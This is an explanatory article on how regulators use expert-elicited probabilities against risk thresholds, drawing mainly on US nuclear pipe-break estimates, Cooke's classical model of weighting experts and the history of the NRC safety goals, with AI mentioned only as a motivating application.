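# Expert probability estimates in regulatory risk thresholds, from nuclear safety, climate and finance to AI

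## What is an elicited probability, and what can it do in a safety rule?

Regulators sometimes limit how probable a disaster may be. When the records are too short to measure that probability, they can ask experts to estimate it. Nuclear regulators have done so for decades. Climate and banking authorities have used such estimates but have also set them aside. Whether to use them is now a question for artificial intelligence (AI) too, where there is no record of extreme harms from which to calculate a probability.

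Operators of US nuclear plants must show that their emergency cooling would cope if the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling circuit broke all the way through. No pipe of that size has ever broken in service. In the 2000s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted to ease the analysis for breaks that were rare enough, so it asked twelve specialists to estimate how often breaks would occur. The NRC published their answers in 2008 in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*. For the widest break in one common type of reactor, the panel's middle estimate is about one in 800 million years of plant operation, which is too rare to check by waiting.

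The figures are still in use. A rule that the NRC proposed in mid-2026, in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, rests partly on them. Power Magazine reported in July 2026 that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, aimed to put a final version before the Commission around the turn of the year.

A number of this kind is an elicited probability, an expert's judgement of how likely an event is, obtained by a set procedure rather than offered casually. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin, 2024) gives the European Food Safety Authority's definition of elicitation, a "systematic, documented and reviewable process" for obtaining judgements from groups of experts as probability distributions. A risk threshold is the limit against which a regulator compares such a number, here one break in 100,000 reactor-years.

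### Belief and frequency

"Probability" has two meanings in this field, and people often switch between them. A frequency is how often something actually happens among many similar cases, while a subjective probability is a degree of belief. *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999), a manual written for the European Commission, ties subjective probability to one person and adds that it can be measured by observing that person's choices. Someone who would as soon bet on a pipe break this year as on drawing the single black ball from an urn of 100,000 holds a probability of 1 in 100,000 for the break, whether or not the pipe breaks. The guide notes that beliefs and observed frequencies coincide in well-defined circumstances.

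In the guide's example, rain tomorrow is an event, which happens or doesn't, and an expert can give it a single probability. The share of rainy days among all days with an average temperature of 20 degrees is a quantity between 0 and 1, and an expert can be unsure of its value. The pipe specialists were asked about quantities of this kind. For each one they gave a middle value, with an even chance of the truth lying on either side, and a lower and an upper bound, with a 5% chance of the truth lying beyond each. Their answers therefore express degrees of belief about a frequency, which is itself a kind of probability.

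The stacking corresponds to two kinds of uncertainty. Even if the specialists knew the break frequency exactly, whether a pipe breaks next year would still be a matter of chance, which is aleatory uncertainty. Their uncertainty about the frequency itself is epistemic, and evidence can reduce it. The NRC recently compared operating experience up to 2004 with experience since then, and its estimates for large breaks were lower based on the newer record.

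Classifying an uncertainty as one kind or the other is harder than the definitions suggest. Cooke and Goossens give the example of the speed at which radioactive dust settles on pasture, which can vary tenfold with the species of grass. If the fields around a nuclear plant hold a single species and nobody knows which, the spread in settling speed is epistemic. If they hold a mixture, much of that spread is natural variation, which research can't remove. If nobody knows whether the fields are mixed, a careful analyst has to analyze both cases. According to the guide, it is always mathematically possible to combine everything into one overall uncertainty. People keep the two kinds separate because decision-makers want to know which uncertainties further research could reduce.

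### Which event, over what period, in what population

A probability is close to meaningless unless the question it answers is clearly stated. Cooke and Goossens distinguish uncertainty, which observation removes, from ambiguity, which only clearer language removes, and they consider removing ambiguity much of an analyst's work. Two experts who give different numbers because they read the question differently are answering different questions, not disagreeing.

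An elicited probability depends first on how the event is defined. In pressurised-water reactors, which keep their cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling, the operating record gives about 3.6 small coolant leaks per thousand plant-years (one plant for one calendar year). Most of these are ruptures of the thin tubes in the steam generators. Excluding the tube ruptures lowers the figure to 0.4, a factor of nine, although nothing new has been learned about the plants. The 2008 estimates also exclude stuck-open valves, dropped crane loads and earthquakes, and they assume that operators follow the safety codes and that regulators keep enforcing them. Quoting these estimates as the chance of losing coolant for any reason therefore misstates the event they cover.

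An elicited probability also depends on the date and length of the period it covers. The panel's mean estimate for a break at least 3 inches wide in a pressurised-water reactor is 16 per million plant-years when the fleet averages 25 years of operation, and 36 per million at 40 years. For the larger breaks, the NRC attributes the expected rise mostly to uncertainty about the future, including forms of decay that nobody has yet seen. Risk accumulates over longer periods. If the chance of a break is one in 100,000 per plant-year, a hundred plants running for forty years, or 4,000 plant-years, have about a 4% chance of at least one break.

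People most easily forget which population an estimate describes. According to the NRC, when the first systematic study of pipe failures in the nuclear industry came out in 1975, reactors had fewer than 200 years of combined service, so the analysts took their frequencies mainly from oil and gas pipelines and corrected for length. Whether those pipelines fairly represent reactor pipes is itself a judgement. The 2008 panel estimated averages for the US commercial fleet, not figures for its worst plant, and did not consider newer designs such as the AP1000. The NRC's 2026 proposal therefore does not extend the resulting pipe size to those designs.

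### One estimate on both sides of a limit

Even when the event, period and population are specified, an uncertain estimate covers a range of values, so someone has to choose one number from that range to compare with a single-number limit. The usual choices are the median (the true value is equally likely to be above or below it), the mean (the average of the possible values, weighted by their probability) and the 95th percentile (the expert sees a 5% chance that the true value is higher).

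Here are three lines from the NRC's 2008 results, converted to breaks per million plant-years. A limit of 1 in 100,000 is 10 on that scale. Boiling-water reactors, the other common type, let the cooling water boil inside the reactor.

| Break at least this wide | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 inches, pressurised-water reactor | 3.4 | 16 | 61 |
| 7 inches, boiling-water reactor | 2.2 | 7.3 | 29 |
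| 7 inches, pressurised-water reactor | 0.31 | 1.6 | 6.1 |

The median estimate for the 3-inch break is well below the limit, but the mean is above it. For the 7-inch break in a boiling-water reactor, the median and mean are below the limit, but the 95th percentile is above it. Only the last row gives the same result in every column.

The columns differ so much because the spread is lopsided. A frequency cannot go below zero, but it can easily be ten or fifty times higher than the median. The NRC's analysts modelled the answers with lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. If the median is $m$ and the bell curve has standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean is $m\,e^{\sigma^2/2}$ and the 95th percentile is $m\,e^{1.645\sigma}$. For the 3-inch break, a 95th percentile 18 times the median implies a $\sigma$ of about 1.75, which puts the mean at 4.7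 times the median, or 16 per million, as in the table. The gap between median and mean therefore comes entirely from uncertainty about the frequency, and it grows from zero as $\sigma$ increases. Once $\sigma$ passes 3.29, the mean exceeds even the 95th percentile, because it is raised so much by possibilities to which the expert gives less than one chance in twenty.

For a bet on a single event, the mean is the consistent choice. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that a pipe breaks with a frequency of one in a million per year, and gives a 10% chance to a frequency of one in 5,000. The median is one in a million, but the expert's probability that the pipe breaks next year is the average over both possibilities, about one in 48,000. Almost all of that comes from the pessimistic possibility, which the median leaves out and which ought to worry a regulator. However, the mean depends most heavily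 on the far tail, where experts know least, so a small change in how someone draws the tail can move it a long way. A 95th percentile is less sensitive to such changes and is easy to interpret as a margin of caution. The NRC took it as the starting point for the pipe rule, though no calculation required that choice.

### How likely is it, and how much is too much?

That choice of column also raises the question of how much risk is acceptable. Even if the panel were exactly right about every pipe, metallurgy has no bearing on whether one break in 100,000 reactor-years is acceptable. That depends on what the electricity is worth, who lives nearby, and how much worse one large accident is than many small ones.

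Cooke and Goossens illustrate this with a firm choosing between investment programmes, some of which could bankrupt it. An analyst can work out the distribution of profits and losses for each programme, but the firm must decide how much risk of ruin to accept for a higher profit. They add that in public regulation, the trade-off between the people who gain and the people who lose belongs at a different level from the technical analysis, though the regulator still has to supply that analysis.

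Experts deserve a hearing on the factual question because they have evidence that others lack, and because observations can show that they are wrong. A specialist who has spent twenty years examining cracked welds knows something about how often welds fail, but that experience gives no comparable advantage in deciding how much danger a town should accept for cheaper power. Observations also change people's degrees of belief and, under the right conditions, make them converge, even though Cooke and Goossens hold that no rational mechanism can make people adopt the same beliefs, any more than the same preferences. Preferences about risk don't have to converge in this way, so two people can agree on every frequency in the table above and still never agree on the limit.

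Experts also have less authority on factual questions than their titles suggest. *Introducing structured expert judgement*, a short primer from Experts in Uncertainty, warns that knowing a field does not make someone good at assessing uncertainty within it. A skilled metallurgist, for example, may give ranges that are far too narrow. One can test whether a given expert's probabilities deserve trust, at least on questions with known answers.

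Estimating a risk and accepting it are hard to separate in practice, mostly because technical documents contain value choices. Choosing the 95th percentile over the median is a decision about how cautious to be, and so, in part, is deciding which harms count as the event. An executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025 told the NRC to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that safety assessments would concentrate on credible, realistic risks. Data can show which accidents fall below a given frequency, but not how rare an accident must be before regulators can ignore it. An agency that presents its threshold as a finding hides a decision that the public might want to dispute.

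### Four roles in a rule

An elicited probability can enter regulation in four ways.

1. Helping to choose the limit. By the panel's 95th percentiles for pressurised-water reactors, a limit of 1 in 100,000 would fall at a break between 3 and 7 inches wide, and a limit of one in a million between 7 and 14 inches, so a regulator can see what each would demand before settling on either.
2. Testing a case against the limit. The NRC put the chance of an earthquake breaking a pipe by bringing down the supports of heavy equipment at about one in a million a year in the two plants it studied, using earthquake-hazard curves of a kind that draws on expert judgement, and left the rule unchanged because that was below 1 in 100,000.
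3. Deriving a surrogate threshold, a limit on something easier to measure that stands in for the risk threshold. The NRC turned 1 in 100,000 into a pipe size and then adjusted the size upward for what the panel had left out; an inspector can measure a pipe.
4. Informing priorities or cost-benefit analysis where there is no limit. In the 1990s the European Commission and the NRC had experts quantify the uncertainty in computer models of what follows a reactor accident, and results of that sort can show which doubts are most worth the research money.

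How accurate the probability must be depends on its role and, when it is tested against a limit, on how close it is to that limit. For the 7-inch break in a pressurised-water reactor, the 95th percentile could be too low by a factor of 1.6 before the verdict changed. For the widest break, 31 inches, it would have to be too low by a factor of more than 100. Errors in the probability behind a surrogate threshold go unnoticed, because after a few years people check only the pipe size. Cost-benefit analysis has no pass-or-fail limit, but any error changes the result proportionally, so overstating the probability tenfold also overstates the benefit of preventing the accident tenfold. Setting priorities requires less accuracy, because a ranking can still hold despite errors that would reverse a pass-or-fail result.

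Sometimes a probability isn't worth eliciting. Cooke and Goossens recommend a full uncertainty analysis only where the result might change which option is chosen. If the firm in their example faced the same chance of ruin under every programme, it could choose between them without estimating that chance.

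## How are experts' probabilities collected, combined and checked?

Most of the time spent on an expert elicitation goes into deciding what to ask, whom to ask and what to do with the answers. Most of the studies reviewed in *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) took between one and three person-months, but a single interview should last no more than half a day, because experts tire after about two hours.

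### Preparing the questions and the panel

The 1999 guide by Cooke and Goossens sets out fifteen steps, nine of which come before the first real interview. The analyst first lists the unknown numbers in the model or rule and checks whether existing data could settle any of them. The rest should be physically possible to measure, but too expensive, slow or harmful to people to measure in practice. The analyst then words each question as an imaginary experiment with an observable result.

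Experts can only answer in terms they already use. Models of a radioactive plume, for example, describe its sideways spread at a distance $x$ downwind as $a x^b$, where $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to data. No expert has an intuition for $a$, whose units change with $b$. The analysts therefore asked for the spread at several distances, which the experts had seen in field measurements, and calculated $a$ and $b$ from the answers. Each question also states which conditions the expert should assume. The expert has to give a wider range to allow for anything relevant that the question leaves out, such as the species of grass or the weather.

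The guide advises choosing a panel with diverse views rather than searching for disinterested experts, because experts have "jobs, mortgages and professional reputations" like everyone else and would disagree even without those interests. Panels in the Delft database, named after the Dutch university where Roger Cooke developed much of this method, range from 4 to 77 people. Each study publishes the experts' names and qualifications, but the open literature does not show who gave which answer, which probably makes it easier for experts to depart from their employer's position.

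A dry run with one expert then shows which questions don't work. At a joint meeting the analyst explains the procedure, and the experts practise on about five questions with known answers. For each quantity they usually give a median, a lower bound and an upper bound, as the pipe specialists did. Some protest that they don't know the answer. The standard reply is that nobody does, and that an expert who is very unsure should give a very wide range.

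### Estimating, discussing and revising

The main protocols share these preparations and differ mostly in what happens once the experts begin to answer.

The oldest method, Delphi, dates from the 1960s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Early versions asked only for a best guess. Cooke and Goossens criticise this in their 1999 guide because a best guess doesn't show how unsure the expert is, and uncertainty is the reason for asking experts. The 2015 review *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* describes reduced social pressure among respondents as a major strength of Delphi compared with other group methods.

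*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a method derived from Delphi that allows more discussion. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first research the question and privately answer it with a range. They then compare the anonymised answers, discuss the reasons for their differences and privately give a second estimate. The analyst averages the second estimates.

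The Sheffield method, known as SHELF, also starts with private estimates. A facilitator then leads a discussion and asks the experts to agree on a single distribution, which should describe what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole debate. In Cooke's classical model, the experts may discuss the issues beforehand, but each then answers alone, and a formula combines the answers, weighting each by how well the expert did on test questions.

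| Protocol | Discussion | Revision | How the group's answer arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Through written summaries, anonymously | Several rounds | Usually the median or mean of the last round |
| IDEA | Open, after a first private estimate | One private revision | Average, usually with equal weights |
| SHELF | Open, led by a facilitator | Within the group | Experts agree on one distribution |
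| Classical model | Before the estimates | None required | Average weighted by test scores |

Discussion helps when experts hold different evidence or have read the question differently, and it is the easiest way to find a misunderstanding. But a confident or senior person can sway the others, whose answers then look like independent agreement. Having experts make a second estimate in private reduces this risk. SHELF is more exposed to it because one persuasive member can shift the single distribution the group reports, though a good facilitator will notice. The SSHAC process, which US nuclear regulators accept for assessing earthquake hazard, also relies heavily on structured debate.

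### Three experts and one limit

Unless the experts agree on one answer, somebody has to pool theirs. Suppose that three experts put the yearly chance of an accident at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and that the regulator's limit is 1 in 10,000. The arithmetic mean is

$$\frac{10^{-3}+10^{-5}+10^{-7}}{3}\approx 3.4\times 10^{-4},$$

or 3.4 in 10,000, which is more than three times the limit. The geometric mean is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together:

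$$\left(10^{-3}\times 10^{-5}\times 10^{-7}\right)^{1/3}=10^{-5}.$$

That is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, so the choice of pooling rule determines whether the same three answers meet the limit.

The most pessimistic expert's estimate accounts for 99% of the arithmetic mean here. If the most optimistic expert moved from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10 billion, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall tenfold, to one in a million. An expert who cares about the result and knows in advance which mean will be used can therefore raise an arithmetic mean with a very high estimate or lower a geometric mean with a very low one.

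There are decent arguments for both the arithmetic and the geometric mean. If the decision-maker thinks that one of the three experts is right but has no idea which, the chance of an accident next year is the arithmetic mean of their estimates. The same reasoning favours the mean over the median when one expert is uncertain about a frequency. The geometric mean suits cases where all three experts are estimating the same quantity and each is off by some factor, as likely too high as too low. Averaging the logarithms lets those errors cancel. Geometric pooling of full distributions also has a technical advantage, which Colson and Cooke (2017) mention in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. It is "externally Bayesian", meaning that the result is the same whether the experts update on shared new evidence before or after their distributions are pooled.

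The choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean depends largely on why the experts disagree. If they accept the same account of how the accident happens and differ over measurements, their errors may well cancel. But if the pessimist has noticed a way for the plant to fail that the others reject or have overlooked, the errors won't cancel, because the failure either can happen or can't. A geometric mean greatly discounts the possibility that it can. For a safety limit, that seems worse than giving the possibility too much weight, so the arithmetic mean is the better default unless the experts' written reasons favor the geometric mean.

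Pooling ranges can mislead in a similar way. Suppose one expert's 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Averaging the lower bounds and the upper bounds gives a range from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either original and overlaps neither. Averaging the two probability distributions instead keeps probability on both original ranges. In 18 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, ranges made by averaging percentiles fitted the true answers so badly that a standard statistical test would reject them at the 5% level, and in 9 it would reject them at the 0.1% level.

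### What should the panel's number represent?

The choice of weights also depends on what the panel is for. Cooke and Goossens distinguish three aims in their 2008 review.

A census is meant to describe the spread of opinion across a scientific community, so an expert's weight depends on how many colleagues hold similar views, whether or not those views are sound. According to NRC guidance on earthquake hazard, an outlier on a panel of five might properly receive a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5 if few people outside the panel share that position. If the pessimist in the three-expert example received 1/100 and the others shared the rest equally, the arithmetic mean would drop to about 1 in 67,000, well within the limit. The mean stays within the limit as long as the pessimist's weight is below about 10%.

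Under political consensus, organisers invite equal numbers of experts from each interest group and weight them all equally, so that no group can complain of exclusion. According to Cooke and Goossens, the panels in the joint European and American studies of reactor accidents followed this reasoning.

Rational consensus, the aim they favour, requires the parties to accept a method before they know its result, but nobody has to adopt that result as a personal belief. A party that later withdraws has to show that the method broke one of four conditions. Outsiders must be able to check the data and repeat the calculation. The experts' estimates must be tested against real observations. The method must give experts no reason to misstate their views, and it must not prejudge them. Willy Aspinall ran such elicitations for the authorities during the volcanic eruption on Montserrat. His slides, *Performance-based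 expert judgement* (2005), quote the reaction that the figure was not the precise one the speaker would have used, "but I can't argue with it".

Dissenters bear a heavy burden of proof, perhaps too heavy. A critic may accept the method in principle but think the analyst picked poor test questions, and a commitment made before anyone had seen the questions can hardly settle whether they are good ones. The review calls the relevance of the test questions the key issue. It adds that if no relevant questions can be found, rational consensus isn't feasible and the analyst should fall back on a census or a political consensus.

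### Cooke's classical model

Cooke designed the classical model to meet those conditions. Each expert answers the questions of interest and a set of test questions, often about ten. The analyst knows the true answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. The test questions must come from the experts' own field, because skill at general-knowledge questions does not predict skill there. The analyst uses the test answers to give each expert two scores.

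The calibration score measures whether the truth falls inside the expert's ranges as often as it should. The three values an expert gives for each quantity create four intervals. If the expert is accurate, the truth should fall below the lower bound 5% of the time, between the lower bound and the median 45% of the time, between the median and the upper bound another 45%, and above the upper bound 5%. With $N$ test questions, let $s_i$ be the share of true answers that fell in interval $i$ and $p_i$ the share that should have. The mismatch is

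$$r = 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i},$$

and the calibration score is the probability that an accurate expert would do at least this badly by chance, read from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

For example, if an expert answers ten questions and one true value falls below the lower bound, four in the next interval, five in the one above it and none beyond the upper bound, the mismatch is about 1.5 and the score is 0.68. If a colleague's ranges are too narrow, so that three true values fall below them, three above and two in each middle interval, the mismatch is about 15 and the score is 0.0018.

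The information score measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are, compared with a flat spread over a range that covers everybody's answers. An expert can always raise it by giving narrower ranges, whether or not they are justified. Cooke's weight for expert $e$ is the product of the two scores, with a cut-off:

$$w_e=\begin{cases}\text{calibration}_e\times\text{information}_e & \text{if calibration}_e\ge\alpha\\ 0 & \text{if calibration}_e<\alpha\end{cases}$$

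The analyst then rescales the weights to add up to one and takes the weighted arithmetic average of the experts' distributions. A program finds the cut-off $\alpha$ by trying the possible values and keeping the one at which the combined distribution scores best. The cut-off also helps make the rule "proper", meaning that in the long run, experts maximise their expected weight only by stating what they really believe.

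Calibration scores vary far more than information scores, so they largely determine the weights. If the overconfident colleague had an information score of 3 and the accurate expert only 1, the products of their calibration and information scores would be 0.0054 and 0.68, and the accurate expert would still receive over 99% of the weight.

A case from the 2008 review shows how the cut-off works. Three portfolio managers and two risk analysts at a Dutch property investor answered test questions by estimating office-rent indices for large cities.

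| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight after cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio manager 1 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 100% |
| Portfolio manager 2 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Portfolio manager 3 | 0.020 | 0.16 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Risk analyst 1 | 0.00006 | 1.54 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Risk analyst 2 | 0.004 | 0.61 | 0.003 | 0 |

The analyst with the most precise answers had by far the worst calibration, but the third manager gave the widest ranges and also scored poorly. The cut-off gave one person all the weight. Without it, the first two managers would have shared nearly all the weight, about two to one.

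People who commission these studies often object to giving an expert zero weight. Cooke and Goossens reply that such an expert still makes the result more robust, because someone else could take over if the leading expert dropped out. The property case is only partly reassuring about robustness. When the analysts left out one rent index at a time and recalculated, the combined distribution changed noticeably for eight of the sixteen indices, by about as much as the experts differed from one another. On Montserrat, Aspinall softened the procedure by choosing a setting that keeps the weights closer together. One disadvantage he lists is that individual calibration scores are harder to justify for volcanoes than in some other fields.

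### How accurate are the results?

Many experts judge their own uncertainty poorly, even in their own fields. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, collected 49 studies from after 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. If all their probabilities had been accurate, only about one in twenty experts would have scored that low by chance.

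Knowing a subject helps somewhat. In an experiment described in Cooke and Goossens's 1999 guide, teachers at a technical training institution gave better calibrated and more informative answers than their students on technical questions, but did no better on general knowledge. The guide also cites a six-year study of Dutch weather forecasters, whose probabilities were much better calibrated up to 12 hours ahead than for later periods.

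Combining experts' estimates helps more reliably than picking one expert by reputation. The large body of evidence on how to combine them comes from the Delft database, which by 2006 held 45 panels and 67,001 individual judgements on subjects from gas pipelines to volcanoes. Cooke and Goossens compared Cooke's weighted average with an equal-weight average and with each panel's best expert. The weighted average beat both in 27 panels and was identical to the best expert's estimates in another 15. The equal-weight average did best in one panel and the best expert in two.

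On a panel about how radioactive material moves through soil, all four experts did badly, and so did every way of combining their estimates. The researchers re-examined the data, found no satisfactory explanation and attributed the result to a small panel and bad luck. In another study, traders gave very well calibrated forecasts of the next morning's opening price on the Amsterdam stock exchange, but predicted it no better than a historical average would have. A well-calibrated expert, whose ranges contain the true value about as often as stated, may therefore still know nothing useful.

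A more serious problem is that the 2008 comparison used the same test questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours any method with adjustable weights. Economists and statisticians address this with cross-validation, setting the weights on some of the questions and judging them on the rest. Robert Clemen, who first raised the issue, left out one question at a time in 14 of the Delft studies and found that performance weights did better in 9, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

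Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and Colson and Cooke repeat his example. One expert says that a coin lands heads 80% of the time, another says 20%, and the record shows equal numbers of heads and tails. The two experts deserve equal weight, so the pooled chance of tails is 50%. Leaving out one tail gives the heads expert four times the weight of the other, so the pooled chance of the omitted tail falls to 32%. Leaving out a head lowers the pooled chance of heads in the same way. Over ten tosses these penalties multiply to a factor of about 100, although nothing is wrong with the weights. The objection is sound, but it doesn't follow that a fairer test would favour performance weights.

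Colson and Cooke ran such a test on 33 newer studies. They set the weights using 80% of the questions, judged them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. On the held-out questions, the combined score was typically 1.4 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.4 times on the questions used to set the weights. In a study labelled San Diego, performance weights scored lower at every split size. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 42.

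Performance weighting's advantage comes almost entirely from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions of those 49 studies, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, while a perfectly accurate assessor would average 0.5. Performance weighting is therefore a little less reliable but much more precise. That suits a decision that depends on a best estimate, but is less useful to a regulator who cares mainly that the upper bound is high enough.

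Another of their results supports asking for ranges even when the client wants only a best guess. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their pooled distributions was close to 200. Across the studies, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times that from pooling distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times that from pooling with performance weights. The paper describes the second figure as a 65% improvement, though a ratio of 1.65 means an error about 39% smaller. Most of that gain comes from pooling whole distributions rather than from weighting the experts by performance.

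Cooke and colleagues tested whether the best experts were merely lucky by shuffling the answers within each panel a thousand times, creating imaginary experts who each had a random mixture of real people's answers. If the differences between experts were due to luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score exceeded those of at least 95% of its shuffled versions, whereas luck would produce two or three such studies. The researchers estimate that luck might explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. These results are good evidence that some people judge uncertainty consistently better than others across a set of similar questions.

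It is harder to establish whether performance-based weights stay better than equal weights on the questions that matter. Cooke devised the method and is an author of most of the favourable studies, although he and his co-authors have made their data available for others to check. The held-out test is also weak, because a panel with ten test questions leaves only two for judging the result. The methods are also compared on the same product of calibration and information that sets the weights. A regulator who cared only about calibration might choose equal weights on this evidence.

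Test questions are also a limited check on experts' estimates for rare disasters. They check whether 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time, but even fifty questions cannot show whether an expert who says 1 in 100,000 should have said 1 in 1,000. In a Dutch study of dike failure, the test questions concerned water levels about 2 metres above a baseline, while the questions of interest concerned levels above 3.5 metres. Skill at the lower level is relevant to the higher one, but someone has to judge how relevant it is.

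The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied forecasts of world events, which can eventually be checked against what happened. His early work found that political experts did no better on average than simple rules of extrapolation. His later Good Judgment Project won a five-year forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. He selected a small group of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-term questions, from more than 3,000 participants. Colson and Cooke see this as support for performance weighting, since selecting this group in effect gives zero weight to the other 98% of participants. They also note that the participants were members of the public predicting current events, not engineers estimating technical quantities.

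Tetlock has also scored much longer-range forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise therefore seems to improve long-range forecasts in some subjects but not others, and finding out which takes decades. Organisations don't always wait for such evidence. The US Defense Intelligence Agency adopted subjective probabilities in 1976 and, according to Cooke and colleagues, dropped them a few years later because nobody had validated them.

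### What an event-free record can confirm

When the event itself has never happened, the record still limits how likely it can be. Suppose that an accident has the same probability $p$ in every year of operation, independently of other years. The chance of seeing none in $n$ years is $(1-p)^n$, which for small $p$ is close to $e^{-pn}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$pn=\ln 20\approx 3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

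If the true rate were higher than $3/n$, a record with no events would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians therefore call $3/n$ the 95% upper bound on the rate.

If a hundred plants run for forty years without the accident, they provide 4,000 plant-years of data, and the upper bound on the accident rate is about 1 in 1,300 per plant-year. Showing from the record alone that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 event-free plant-years. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000, or 3,000 years for the same hundred plants. A single accident in $n$ plant-years raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. When there is only one system to observe, such as one volcano, each calendar year adds only one year to the record.

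The calculation also assumes that all the years are alike. Old plants wear out, operators learn, and designs change, so adding more plants and decades increases $n$ but makes the years less comparable. Experts therefore have to judge which years to count, though this is far easier than guessing the rate without data.

An accident record that is too short to prove that a limit is met can still help to choose between experts. Suppose the three earlier estimates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million are equally likely to be right, and 4,000 plant-years then pass without an accident. The chance of this record would be under 2% if the highest estimate were right, so Bayes' rule cuts that estimate's weight from a third to just under 1%. The arithmetic mean falls from 3.4 in 10,000 to about 1 in 71,000, which meets the limit of 1 in 10,000. The record does little to distinguish the other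 two estimates, which differ by a factor of a hundred, because its chance is 96% under the middle estimate and 99.96% under the lowest. Their weights therefore remain nearly equal.

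## How did nuclear regulators come to rely on expert probabilities?

Early US reactor rules listed the accidents a plant had to survive, without using probabilities. For earthquakes, the applicant identified the largest credible one near the site and designed the plant for its shaking. Applicants and regulators then argued over whether that choice was conservative enough. According to the NRC's 2012 *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies*, nobody could say how conservative it was without having quantified the uncertainty. Analysts later estimated how often shaking at each existing plant would exceed the level it was designed for, and the median estimates varied between plants by nearly two orders of magnitude.

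### The Reactor Safety Study

The first attempt to put numbers on reactor risk was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about sixty staff and consultants for three years. Their main tool was the event tree, which starts from a mishap and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails once in 100 times, that branch ends in an uncooled core once in 100,000 years. The team added up all such branches and estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

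Many of the branch probabilities were based on little data. The analysts filled the gaps with judgement, but they used no formal method for eliciting it or expressing their uncertainty. The executive summary nonetheless compared the risk from a hundred reactors with the risk from falling meteorites.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the NRC. The reviewers approved of event trees and wanted the agency to use them more. They couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were confident that it had greatly understated the uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable, but it kept the method.

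That March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators, misreading the situation, cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had ranked small leaks and human error as bigger risks than the large pipe breaks that the rules focused on, and this ranking turned out to be more useful than the team's estimate of total risk.

### The safety goals and a stand-in for them

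The NRC could now calculate risk, but it had no official limit to compare it with until it adopted safety goals in an August 1986 policy statement. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Given US death rates of roughly 5 in 10,000 a year for accidents and 2 in 1,000 for cancer, the two limits come to about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year. The Commission chose to compare the mean risk estimate with these limits.

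To test a plant against these goals, an analyst has to follow an accident from the first failure through the melting core, the containment building, the wind and the evacuation to a count of deaths. Each stage adds uncertainty. In 1990 the NRC therefore settled on a surrogate threshold that stops at the core: the frequency of core damage should be no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. This is much easier to calculate, but it takes the later stages for granted. A plant exactly at the limit meets the cancer goal only if core damage would give the average person within ten miles less than a 2% chance of fatal cancer, because

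$$10^{-4}\times 0.02 = 2\times 10^{-6}.$$

Someone still has to judge whether 2% is right. The NRC later added a second surrogate, for large early releases of radioactivity, to cover deaths soon after an accident.

Formal elicitation began with NUREG-1150, a study of severe accidents at five US plants. Critics objected to the loose use of experts in the 1987 draft, so the NRC's analysts redid much of the work with seven expert panels and a set procedure. The panels judged matters that nobody could test at full scale, such as how much pressure a melting core would put on the containment.

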